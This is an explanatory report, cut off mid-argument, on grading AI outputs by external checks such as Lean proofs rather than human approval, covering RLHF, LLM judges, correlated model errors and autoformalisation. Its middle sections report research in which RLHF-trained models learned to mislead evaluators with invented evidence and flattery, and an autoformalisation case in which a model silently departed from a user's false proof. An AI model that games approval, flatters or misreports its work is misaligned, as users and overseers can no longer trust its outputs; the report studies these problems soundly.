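# Checking AI outputs against external truth instead of human agreement

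## What makes a standard external

Developers of AI language models need to know which of a model's answers, programs, proofs, summaries and forecasts are good. They use this information in training, to adjust the model towards outputs that score well, and in evaluation, to compare one model with another. Much of the grading depends on people, who read the outputs and mark the ones they prefer. Sometimes a second model grades in their place, and its makers check it by how well it agrees with people. If the judges share a mistaken belief, the grades will be wrong in the same way.

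A standard is external if, once someone has fixed it, the result of applying it does not depend on what the judges believe about the answer. Some questions have such a standard. A computer can check a proof line by line, a programmer can run code on inputs whose correct output is known, a reader can look up a quotation, and a forecaster can wait for the event.

### Grading by approval

The usual way to train a model on human judgement is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company hired 40 contractors to rank several outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. It then trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which output the contractors would prefer, and tuned the language model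 to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. The researchers write that this aligns the model with "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and the researchers themselves.

The mathematics is short. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the formula in common use, the Bradley–Terry–Luce model. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores that the reward model gives to two answers to one prompt. Then

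P(a person prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the probability to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. In an example from Liu and colleagues, someone asked two models who the president of South Africa was. One answered Jacob Zuma, and the other answered Cyril Ramaphosa, with a warning that political positions change. The rater preferred the second answer, which was also the true one, but the formula has no term for who held the office. If the rater had believed that Zuma was still president and chosen accordingly, the same training would have pushed the scores the other way.

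Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so adding ten points to every answer's score changes nothing. The scale therefore has no mark above which answers are correct. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is often just the better of those on offer, and that every answer in a comparison may be wrong. Companies also collect ratings from one to five, or a thumbs up or down from users, but these are opinions too. Annotators work under instructions and time pressure, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, and may reward a wrong answer for its confident tone.

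Because human grading is slow and expensive, developers increasingly use LLM judges, which are language models that grade other models' outputs. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) proposed having the judge compare two answers, score a single answer, or grade an answer with a reference solution provided. In the paper's tests, OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another. The researchers took this as grounds for using GPT-4 in place of human graders.

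Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* that researchers still usually validate LLM judges by their agreement with people. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) counts a model as a human-like judge if its average agreement falls within one standard deviation of the human mean. Pairs of human raters averaged 0.801 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that discounts agreement by chance. Under this rule, a model would score lower for being right where all the human raters were wrong. Cong and colleagues had 17 models rate 1,600 machine-written news summaries that people had already rated. The rank correlation between the two panels' estimates of quality was 0.37, and it rose to 0.69 when they kept only the expert humans and the larger models. Both correlations measure agreement between the panels, so neither would change if a summary misstated its article and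 every judge missed the error.

Human ratings work well when the developer wants to measure approval. Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style, and readers can judge whether a reply sounds warm to a nervous speaker. Ratings become a problem when they are also used for questions whose answers don't depend on the reader, because readers can prefer a wrong answer to a correct one.

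### Ground truth and its stand-ins

The ground truth is the actual answer to a question, whether or not anyone knows it. Nobody can feed the ground truth itself into a grading program, so graders use a stand-in. One stand-in is the reference answer, which is the answer in a test's key. It may be wrong, but it can still prevent many grading errors. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to ten maths questions, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials under the default prompt, and in 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference answer.

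Another stand-in is the consensus label, which is set by majority vote or agreement among several judges. In *Tiny Moves* (2026), two human annotators looked for errors independently, and an error counted as present only if both flagged it. This is a reasonable precaution against false alarms, but it also means that a real error is recorded as no error if only one annotator caught it.

Whoever or whatever applies a standard to an output and returns a verdict is the checker. It may be a program, a procedure or a person. Often it needs a specification, a precise statement of what an output must satisfy to count as correct. A sound checker never accepts a wrong output, and a complete checker never rejects a correct one:

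- sound: if the checker accepts, the output is correct;
- complete: if the output is correct, the checker accepts.

Either property is trivial to get alone, since a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Real checkers usually achieve one better than the other. A program that compares answers with a key character by character will reject "1/2" where the key has "0.5", so it is incomplete, though it is sound as long as the key is right. Testing code on a handful of inputs is unsound, because wrong code may happen to pass them all.

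Some authors use "sound" and "complete" the other way round. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) look for errors rather than correct answers, and they call their method sound when every violation it finds is real. In this report, a method that raises no false alarms is complete.

### Would the verdict survive a change of mind?

A standard is external if the verdict on an output would stay the same even if every judge came to hold the opposite view of the answer, while the output, the standard and the world stayed exactly as they are.

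If the raters changed their minds, the preference label on the South African president would change too. So would the verdict of a reward model trained on the reversed labels, and that of an LLM judge whose own view had flipped, but a thermometer reading would stay the same.

An answer key can depend on human opinion even if the program that compares answers with it does not. If annotators filled in the key by majority vote, the key and the verdict would have been different had they believed otherwise. "Every judge" therefore has to include the people who wrote the key.

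A coin toss and a rule that accepts any answer longer than 200 words both pass the test, but a useful standard must also give verdicts that track the ground truth. Soundness and completeness describe how well it does that. A person can still misapply an external standard, for example by misreading a table because she expected a different number. Her belief then makes the check wrong, but the number in the table is unchanged and a second reader can find it.

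A human report can also be an external standard. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, distinguish "human prejudgement", where an expert approves an action before anyone has seen its consequences, from "grounded" rewards, which arise from the consequences themselves. An expert's opinion of a cake recipe is prejudgement. They count an eater's report that the cake was tasty as grounded, because the cake would taste the same to the eater even if all pastry chefs changed their minds about the recipe. In support of grounding, they argue that an AI system trained to match expert answers from a thousand years ago might have explained physical events in theistic terms and scored well against the consensus of its day. They also argue, without measuring the effect, that prejudgement usually limits performance because an agent cannot discover strategies that its raters fail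 to appreciate.

People always choose the standard, even when it is external. Silver and Sutton imagine a user who asks an assistant to improve his fitness, and a reward that combines his heart rate, sleep and step count. Choosing those three measures is a debatable judgement, since a man can double his step count and ruin a knee. But once they are chosen, the number of steps he took doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. In RLHF, the company decides what contractors should look for, and each verdict is still a contractor's opinion. The test for an external standard considers only how verdicts are reached, so a standard can pass even though people chose it. This differs from the objection that no standard is external because people choose and interpret them all.

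### Five claims and what could check them

The sum of two even numbers is even because of how "even" is defined. Write the numbers as 2a and 2b, with a and b whole; their sum is 2(a + b), which is again twice a whole number. This proof covers every pair, whereas checking pairs one by one would never end because there are infinitely many. The proof can be written in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that lets a computer check every step. The proof would pass this check even if every mathematician believed the sum was odd.

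Checking the claim "this function sorts any list" requires a specification. The specification must say that the output is in ascending order and contains the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Without the second requirement, a function that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. A programmer can then run the function on a thousand lists, and a single failure would refute the claim. Passing all thousand tests would not establish it, because the claim covers every possible list. For example, a function that drops duplicates will pass every test in which no item repeats. A proof that covers all possible lists would establish the claim for the function as written.

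A reader can check whether a named paper reports a given figure by opening the paper. For example, Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases, against 41% for its predecessor GPT-3, on tasks where the answer should have used only the text supplied. A reader who finds this figure in the paper has established attribution, which means that a named source supports the claim. Attribution doesn't show that 21% was the true rate. Authors also revise their papers, so a careful writer names the version.

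The forecast "inflation will exceed 3% next year" can be checked against a statistical office's figures, but only after the year is over. Before then, somebody has to specify the country, the price index, whether the figure is the average over the year or the change from one December to the next, and whether later revisions count. A forecaster who leaves these open can claim to have been right under several different outcomes. Once they are fixed, the official figure can show that a forecast was wrong even if every economist on a panel agreed with it.

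The sentence "The central bank was right to raise rates" contains several claims. The bank's minutes show whether it raised them, and published statistics show whether inflation fell afterwards. Whether inflation fell because of the rise depends on what would have happened without it, which economists can estimate with models but nobody observed. Whether the bank was "right" also depends on whether lower inflation was worth the lost jobs or growth, which is a value judgment. A poll of economists would yield a consensus label for the whole sentence, but external standards exist for only some of its parts.

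### Why an answer may be unavailable

The inflation forecast and the verdict on the central bank both lack a checker today, for different reasons, and the remedies differ as well.

Sometimes the answer is not known yet. Fluri and colleagues give forecasting as an example, because one can't measure how accurate a model's forecasts are until each question resolves. Waiting is enough to solve this problem, but it is little help to someone who must act on the forecast now.

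An answer can also exist but take more resources to find than the supervisor has. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, model a supervisor with a fixed budget for checking. If a check fits within the budget, the supervisor learns its result; otherwise, the supervisor sees only the question and the response. Their example is a question about what "Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study" concluded about mitochondrial decay. In one possible world, the study exists and the response describes it correctly. In another, the researcher does not exist and the model has invented everything. If looking up the study would exceed the budget, the supervisor sees the same text in both worlds and gives the same reward, so training on that reward cannot teach the model to answer in one world and abstain in the other. A larger budget would solve this problem. Mason and Anand prove their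 result only within their formal model and say that its fit to real systems is open to argument, though the problem itself is familiar.

Paying the same judges more does not help when the question exceeds their ability. Chess is the standard example. Anyone who knows the rules can see who won a game, but programs such as Leela Chess Zero play so far above human level that no grandmaster can reliably say whether the program evaluated a difficult position correctly. Fluri and colleagues distinguish this problem from labels that are merely expensive. Here the judges need a better tool or a way to catch errors without knowing the answer.

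Other answers are unobservable because they concern what would have happened otherwise. If a court refuses bail because it expects the suspect to commit another crime, nobody can find out whether he would have committed one. The same problem applies to the central bank's decision. Comparing similar cases can give an estimate, usually of an average over many people, but no amount of time or money will reveal what this suspect would have done.

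Finally, some questions may have no factual answer. Fluri and colleagues assume in their formal framework that the truth exists even where it is unknown, but they also note that people may simply disagree about the right decision in a legal case, especially over fairness. If there is no fact about what is fair, a consensus label on the question only counts opinions, though that count may still be useful. People often disagree about whether a given question has a factual answer. Someone who thinks that fairness does have a right answer will treat a bail decision like a chess position, as a question with an answer that the present judges are not good enough to see.

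## When agreement and correctness come apart

A majority vote is a good check when the judges' mistakes cancel out. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out how reliable a majority is in that case. On a jury, if one juror mishears a date and another sleeps through some testimony, the rest can outvote them. But if all twelve believe the same lying witness, counting their votes will not reveal the mistake.

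### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet considered a group that chooses between two answers, one of them correct, by majority vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* lists his two premises: each judge is more likely to be right than wrong (competence), and whether one judge is right has no bearing on whether another is (independence). If both hold, a larger group is more reliable than a smaller one, and the probability that the majority is right approaches 100% as the group grows.

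For an odd number n of judges who are each right with probability p,

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick which k judges are right. With 11 judges, the sum covers the cases in which 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 or all 11 are right. At p = 0.6 it comes to 75%, and 101 such judges would reach about 98%. At p = 0.4 the 11 judges are right only 25% of the time, and adding more makes the result worse, so the best panel is a single judge.

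Shared errors can undo most of the gain from majority voting. Suppose two-thirds of the questions are plain, and each judge gets them right 80% of the time. The other third contain a trap, and each judge gets those right only 20% of the time. Each judge is then right on 60% of questions overall. A majority of 11 judges is right on 99% of the plain questions and 1% of the traps, or 66% overall, instead of the 75% it would reach if errors were independent. A thousand judges would do no better than 67%, the share of questions without a trap. The vote split can't be used to identify the traps, since it is about nine to two on both kinds of question.

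Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* that the premises of competence and independence are in tension, and the trap questions show one way this can happen. Across all the questions, the judges are competent but their errors are not independent. Their errors are independent on the traps alone, but there the judges are not competent. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that the claim that huge groups are infallible rests on unjustified premises, while the more modest claim that larger groups are more reliable still holds. In the example, reliability rises from 60% for a single judge to 66% for 11, but it never exceeds 67%.

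### Different models, same mistakes

Language models can share errors because they learn from much of the same human writing. A model trained to predict text can learn the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains along with facts about anatomy. "TruthfulQA: Measuring How Models Mimic Human Falsehoods" (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced an early test for this kind of error. The problem still matters for anyone who polls several models, because two companies can train their models separately and both end up with the same myth.

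In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often models make the same mistake. They took multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and one with 349, and looked at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On the first leaderboard, the two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On the second, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

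This affects LLM judges. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers in place of the answer key, the judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted every wrong answer that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever its own were incorrect.

Some of the shared "errors" may be mistakes in the answer key. If the reference answer is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer will appear to make the same mistake, and this will happen most often with accurate models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) mentions flawed questions, along with shared training data, as a possible reason why OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude models shared confident wrong answers. That comparison used only 46 science questions.

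One experiment avoids the problem by using questions with no correct answer. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) showed models random 32-character strings and made them choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models still agreed well above chance, with correlations as high as 0.35. So models share habits of answering as well as beliefs, though the experiment doesn't measure how much of their agreement on real questions comes from those habits.

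The same team tested whether polling helps. They asked each of five open models every question 25 times and combined the 125 answers to each question in five ways, including weighting answers by the models' stated confidence and choosing the answer that was more popular than the models had predicted. On four sets of questions with two possible answers, no method consistently beat a single answer from a single model. On forecasts of events after the models' training, every method did about as well as chance.

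*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern with 15 models. The majority was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4%. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Comparing the vote with the best model is a little unfair, because nobody could have identified that model without the answer key, but the results show how often a vote can reject a correct answer that at least one model gave.

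Voting works much better on some tasks. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) had one strong model write 12 candidate solutions to each problem, then used agreement across several models to choose among them. On every benchmark that still left room for improvement, this method beat all the other selection methods that had no access to the answers. On AIME-24, a set of competition maths problems, it did as well as a selector that knew the answers. The paper attributes the method's success to errors that differ from model to model.

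The form of the question probably explains part of the disagreement. The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so wrong answers can scatter, whereas a multiple-choice question may lead many models to the same wrong option. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues report results consistent with this. They collected 200 attempts at each of 128 problems from two maths sets and looked at the problems where the most frequent answer was wrong. That answer made up 65–87% of the wrong attempts on the easier set, MATH, but only 20–63% on AIME. They attribute the success of voting in maths to programs that filter out wrong answers. The jury result suggests that voting can work without such a program when errors are scattered.

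### When the judges copy one another

Judges can also lose their independence by exchanging views. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) studied groups of small open models that discussed factual claims, and some of the models confidently agreed on false ones. Gupta (2026), in *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus*, asked whether a limited number of checks against the source can correct a group that has agreed on a false claim.

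The group in Gupta's experiment keeps a shared record of 16 slots, which should all hold the same value, A or B. Fourteen start out wrong. At an ordinary step, a model reads three slots drawn at random and writes what it takes to be the right value into another randomly chosen slot. Gupta picked the true value at random, so the model cannot know it from training, and it is reasonable for the model to go along with two slots out of three. A check replaces the content of one random slot with the true value.

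Suppose a share x of the slots is wrong and the model always follows the majority of the three it reads. It then writes a wrong value with probability

g(x) = 3x² − 2x³.

With 14 of 16 slots wrong, x is 0.875 and g(x) is 0.96, so the record tends to get worse. Once fewer than half are wrong, the same rule moves the record towards the truth. The checks therefore only have to bring the share of wrong slots below half, and the ordinary steps then tend to correct the rest. In this idealised model, nine checks bring the expected share below half, but chance still matters with so few slots, and the record recovers only 52% of the time. It takes 23 checks to raise that to 95%.

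Gupta then ran the procedure with two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 mini and the smaller GPT-4.1 nano. Each run had 128 steps, 12 of which were checks. The checks were all at the start, evenly spread, or all at the end. The table shows the average share of slots still wrong when the run ended.

| Model | Early checks | Spread checks | Late checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 34% | 60% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 51% | 42% | 31% |

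Each combination had only 18 runs. When Gupta compared early and late checks with spread ones, all four differences were consistent with zero, so the experiment does not show that any timing is better. The late figures also make the method look better than it is. If a record is entirely wrong, 12 random checks will leave 46% of it wrong on average, because some of them hit the same slot twice. GPT-4.1 mini's late result is what we would expect if the group had learned nothing before the checks began. With early checks, the same model ended with a fully correct record in 11 runs and a fully wrong one in 6.

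Gupta points out that a system needs to check the source only once if it can copy the verified value into every slot. His result matters for systems that can't do this, where a correct entry has to stay correct while neighbouring entries are wrong. In either case, 14 matching entries are poor evidence if most of them are copies.

### Training towards approval

Competence can fail as well as independence, possibly because of the training itself. Human raters have known weaknesses that a model can learn to exploit. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reviews work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that raters in Anthropic's preference data were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs.

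In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two tasks with known answers to test whether training on approval makes a model better or only more convincing. In the first, a model answered a two-choice question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed every benchmark test for that problem (34 on average).

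For the reading task, the researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. They judged outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task, without knowing which was which.

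The reading task had two versions. One reward model had learned from people's judgements of arguments about such passages, and the other from general preferences on the website Chatbot Arena. For programming, the reward was passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how the students checked code. Correctness barely improved in any version, but approval rose in all three:

| Task | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
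|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% on a two-choice question is worse than tossing a coin. If the evaluators' errors were independent, a majority vote of 11 of them would be right only 28% of the time. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so laziness doesn't explain the change. Those programs were harder to read, and incorrect ones could still pass every test a student had written. On the reading task, the trained model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, correctness did improve, and the model misled people far less often when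 it was wrong.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later raised a serious objection to the study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They went through the study's code and found that the training software cut each story off after about 480 tokens. By GPT-4o's estimate, this left 86–88% of the examples without the information needed to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story. Training could therefore do almost nothing to reward true answers, though it could still reward persuasive ones. On the programming task, the software also cut off about a third of the problem statements.

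Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward, and their first run reproduced the original pattern in training. They then supplied the full stories, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they used the new model with the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text explains much of the result, and the change of model or prompt explains some of it.

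Wen's team replied that they limited the information by design, because the human judges in earlier research had not seen whole stories either. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other aids, and that Wen's paper never mentions the restriction. This omission matters because the paper claims to study training as developers normally do it.

But Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. That study still shows that people approved many more wrong answers from these models after training, even though they had the passage in front of them and were offered a bonus for being right. It is now unclear how often normal training produces such models. The critics accept that optimising for approval gives a model an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the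 model flattered users so much that it became unreliable.

### Ratings with no opinion behind them

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that annotators, unlike Condorcet's judges, often have no view to report. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and may answer differently a few months later. The same thing happens in preference data. One annotator gave the same exchange ("Hello" followed by a standard offer of help) scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another rated the harm of two similar requests to sabotage a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0.

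The second case comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts meant the same thing, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. The less consistent half of the annotators also rated harm about 13 points lower than the rest, so the inconsistency did not average out. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

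The flips show that the label depends heavily on who is on the panel, but not that the new labels are better. Someone can be perfectly consistent by rating every prompt at 100 without thinking, so a filter for consistency may just favour severe raters. The paper leaves open whether filtering improves the models trained on the data. Whether annotators have any authority over what counts as harmful is a separate dispute about values.

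Ghafouri and colleagues expect aggregating ratings to work when annotators understand the question the same way, already have stable views on it, and can express those views through the rating form. Many comparisons between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one probably meet these conditions.

### When expert agreement is the best evidence

Most people cannot rerun a clinical trial, so the agreement of specialists is the best evidence they have on whether a drug is safe, and they are usually right to rely on it. Even researchers who measure human error depend on agreement. The answer key for Wen and colleagues' reading task came from panels of three to five readers who had no time limit, while the evaluators who disagreed with them had three minutes. It is hard to think of a better standard for questions about what a passage implies.

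Under Condorcet's premises, such agreement is more trustworthy when the experts are competent, and they are more likely to be competent if they regularly find out whether they were right. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but a scholar who predicts the effects of a constitution over fifty years may never find out. Even in fields with good feedback, experts make mistakes about research claims, so a good record is a reason for confidence but doesn't guarantee that they are right.

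Independence depends on how the experts reached their view. If rival teams in several countries run separate trials with different methods and all find that a drug lowers blood pressure, a single mistake is unlikely to explain all the results. Their agreement also reflects external checks, because each team measured patients' blood pressure. But agreement among ten specialists whose only evidence is the same trial adds little to what that trial showed. A lack of dissent is stronger evidence when a dissenter could publish and would gain from being right.

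## Formal proof: what a machine-checked theorem guarantees

Mathematicians usually accept a new theorem after referees have read the proof and found no mistake. But even expert referees who want to catch errors skim steps that look routine, and a proof of several hundred pages has many of those. In Lean, a program checks the routine steps as strictly as the rest.

### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, the earlier proof that the sum of two even numbers is even looks like this:

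```
theorem sum_of_evens (m n : Int)
    (hm : ∃ a, m = 2 * a) (hn : ∃ b, n = 2 * b) :
    ∃ c, m + n = 2 * c := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

Everything before ":= by" is the formal statement. The symbol ∃ means "there is", so "∃ c, m + n = 2 * c" means in Lean that m + n is even. The rest is the proof. The two "obtain" lines introduce the names a and b. The last line uses a + b as c and calls omega, a program for integer arithmetic, to show that m + n = 2(a + b).

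Lean turns these instructions into a proof term, a single expression that contains the whole argument. In Lean's logic, a statement is a type, like "integer" or "list of integers", and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. For example, a proof of "some c exists with m + n = 2c" is a pair containing a number c and a proof that m + n = 2c. To check a proof, Lean therefore only has to check that the proof term has the right type. Compilers do a similar check when they reject code that sums a number and a list.

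Lean's kernel checks proof terms. It is small compared with the rest of the system, and it is the only part that has to work correctly for the check to be reliable. Helpers such as omega can be long and complicated, and an AI model may have written the whole proof, but the helpers and the model only propose terms. If omega has a bug and builds a faulty term, the kernel rejects it. Programmers have also written separate kernels in other languages, so a sceptic can check a published proof with software that shares no code with the original.

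Every proof starts from axioms, statements that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects, such as 1/2 and 2/4, as the same. The third is a form of the axiom of choice, which lets a proof pick an object from any collection that isn't empty. Users can add other axioms, and a false one can make every statement provable, so Lean has a command that lists the axioms a theorem depends on.

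The same command reveals any use of "sorry", a placeholder for a missing proof. Lean accepts "sorry" with a warning so that people can fill the gap later. In August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions, with Lean proofs, to ten old problems. Quartz (2026) reported that the files contained no "sorry", which it took to mean that Lean had verified every step.

A careful reader also checks the axioms and the statement. In *New Member*, a post on Lean's forum, Washburn (2025) presented 9,250 lines of code, with no "sorry" and no added axioms, as a proof of Yang–Mills existence and mass gap, an open problem in mathematical physics. The proof was based on his own framework, Recognition Science. In his final theorem, he proves that some object satisfies a condition named "is_pure_su3_ym". Whether this concerns Yang–Mills theory depends on how his files define the condition, and the kernel doesn't check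 definitions against physics. Mathematicians continued to treat the problem as open.

If Lean's kernel accepts a proof term that contains no "sorry" and uses only the standard axioms, the formal statement follows from those axioms. Lean is therefore a sound checker of formal statements, unless the kernel has a bug or the axioms contradict one another. It isn't complete, because it rejects correct arguments that omit steps a human reader would fill in.

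### Three questions about one theorem

When a company publishes a theorem as a paper with Lean code attached, a reader can ask three questions:

1. Has Lean proved the formal statement?
2. Does the formal statement say what the theorem in the paper says?
3. Is the proof in the paper correct?

The kernel checks only that the formal proof establishes the formal statement. Someone who understands both the formal statement and the paper's version has to check that they match, and someone has to read the paper's proof to check that it is correct. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen discusses an OpenAI result that goes beyond a theorem he proved in 2016. He had not yet digested the proof, but presumed it was correct because there was supposedly a Lean formalisation. That is a good reason to believe the theorem, but a weaker reason to believe the written proof.

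AI systems now do much of the translation from ordinary mathematical text into Lean, which is called autoformalisation. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show with a school-level example how a wrong proof can come out of it as a right one. The theorem is that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. This is true because

p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1),

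and a square is never negative, nor is x + 1 when x ≥ −1. Bastounis and colleagues wrote a false proof in which the exponents are the wrong way round:

p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)².

At x = 0 the polynomial equals 1, but this product equals −1. The false proof's claim that both factors are non-negative for every x ≥ −1 also fails at x = 0.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was given a false proof of a theorem and asked to write the argument in Lean code that compiles. The model worked out the correct factorisation and returned a valid Lean proof. The formal statement it proved matched the theorem, but the written proof was still wrong.

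Most users would probably welcome the correction, but the successful compilation would have misled someone who wanted to know whether their own argument worked. In this kind of autoformalisation, the model revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts a proof of the theorem. A faithful translation of a false step can never pass, so when the written proof contains one, the model can succeed only by departing from the text. Successful compilation therefore shows that the theorem holds, but not that the written proof is correct.

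The model may also depart from a written proof that is correct. In another example from Bastounis and colleagues, the written proof showed that a certain quantity is non-negative by rewriting a matrix in terms of its eigenvalues and adding up their squares. GPT-6 Astra's Lean proof added up the squares of the matrix entries instead. Both arguments are valid, but Lean did not check the written one.

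### The Navier–Stokes proof on paper and in Lean

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. As Quanta Magazine explains, mathematicians did not know whether the equations' solutions always behave well, or whether a tiny part of the fluid can start to flow infinitely fast. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal system had proved that such a breakdown can happen. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented a paper and a Lean formalisation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the company said it had established two of the official formulation's four statements, C and D, and that the formalisation took GPT-6 Astra a further 17 hours. Both statements allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid.

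Bastounis and colleagues compared the paper with the code. One mismatch concerns a lemma about functions on a torus, which is a square with its opposite edges joined. Let N be the operation of differentiating a function in a certain fixed direction, and let N⁻¹ undo it. The lemma bounds the derivatives of N⁻¹F by the derivatives of F. Write ‖G‖ᵣ for the largest absolute value that G or any of its derivatives up to order r reaches. Then the two versions are

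- paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Cₘ · ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Kₘ · ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

where Cₘ and Kₘ are constants that do not depend on F. The Lean bound is weaker, because it needs control over one more derivative of F.

The extra derivative comes from the way each proof adds up a Fourier series, which breaks F into waves of different frequencies k. Undoing N can enlarge the wave at frequency k by a factor of about 1 + |k|, and taking m derivatives enlarges it by about |k|ᵐ. But if F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, that wave starts out no larger than a constant times (1 + |k|)^(−(m + 4)). Multiplying the three together gives

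(1 + |k|)^(m + 1 − (m + 4)) = (1 + |k|)^(−3).

In two dimensions, the sum over all frequencies is finite whenever the exponent is below −2, so −3 is enough for the paper's bound. The Lean proof uses an auxiliary result with the exponent −4, which requires one more derivative. A reader can check by hand that the paper's exponents are consistent, but the Lean theorem that Bastounis and colleagues examined does not establish the paper's bound.

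The other mismatch is in a step towards proving that two solutions of a fluid problem are identical. The paper bounds a term involving pressure using only the size of the difference between the two velocities. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies from place to place. To prove its bound, the paper cites a published theorem about an operator, while the Lean code takes a different route that needs only an easier case of that theorem. Bastounis and colleagues say the two bounds are hard to compare.

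Neither mismatch is an error in the mathematics. Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, but deny that it guarantees the intermediate steps in OpenAI's paper, so they want the paper to go through ordinary peer review. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reported that Hansen thinks the code reflects a solution to the problem. OpenAI told the newspaper that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

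This is a fair criticism of how OpenAI described its code. It presents the code as a formalisation of the paper's results, which is true of the main theorem but not of the lemma on the torus. But Bastounis and colleagues overstate their case when they write that a correct formal proof gives no information about the written one. A Lean proof of the same theorem rules out a counterexample to the paper's conclusion. It also makes a serious mistake in the paper less likely if most of the lemmas in the two proofs match, though we can't know how many do from two worked examples.

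### Is faithful translation possible in general?

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system can be guaranteed to translate all mathematics faithfully. They describe the task as harder than any computational problem. Their argument has five steps:

1. A trustworthy translator must give an answer for every text, either a faithful translation or the verdict that the text can't be translated.
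2. If a text refers to an object that does not exist, it has no faithful translation.
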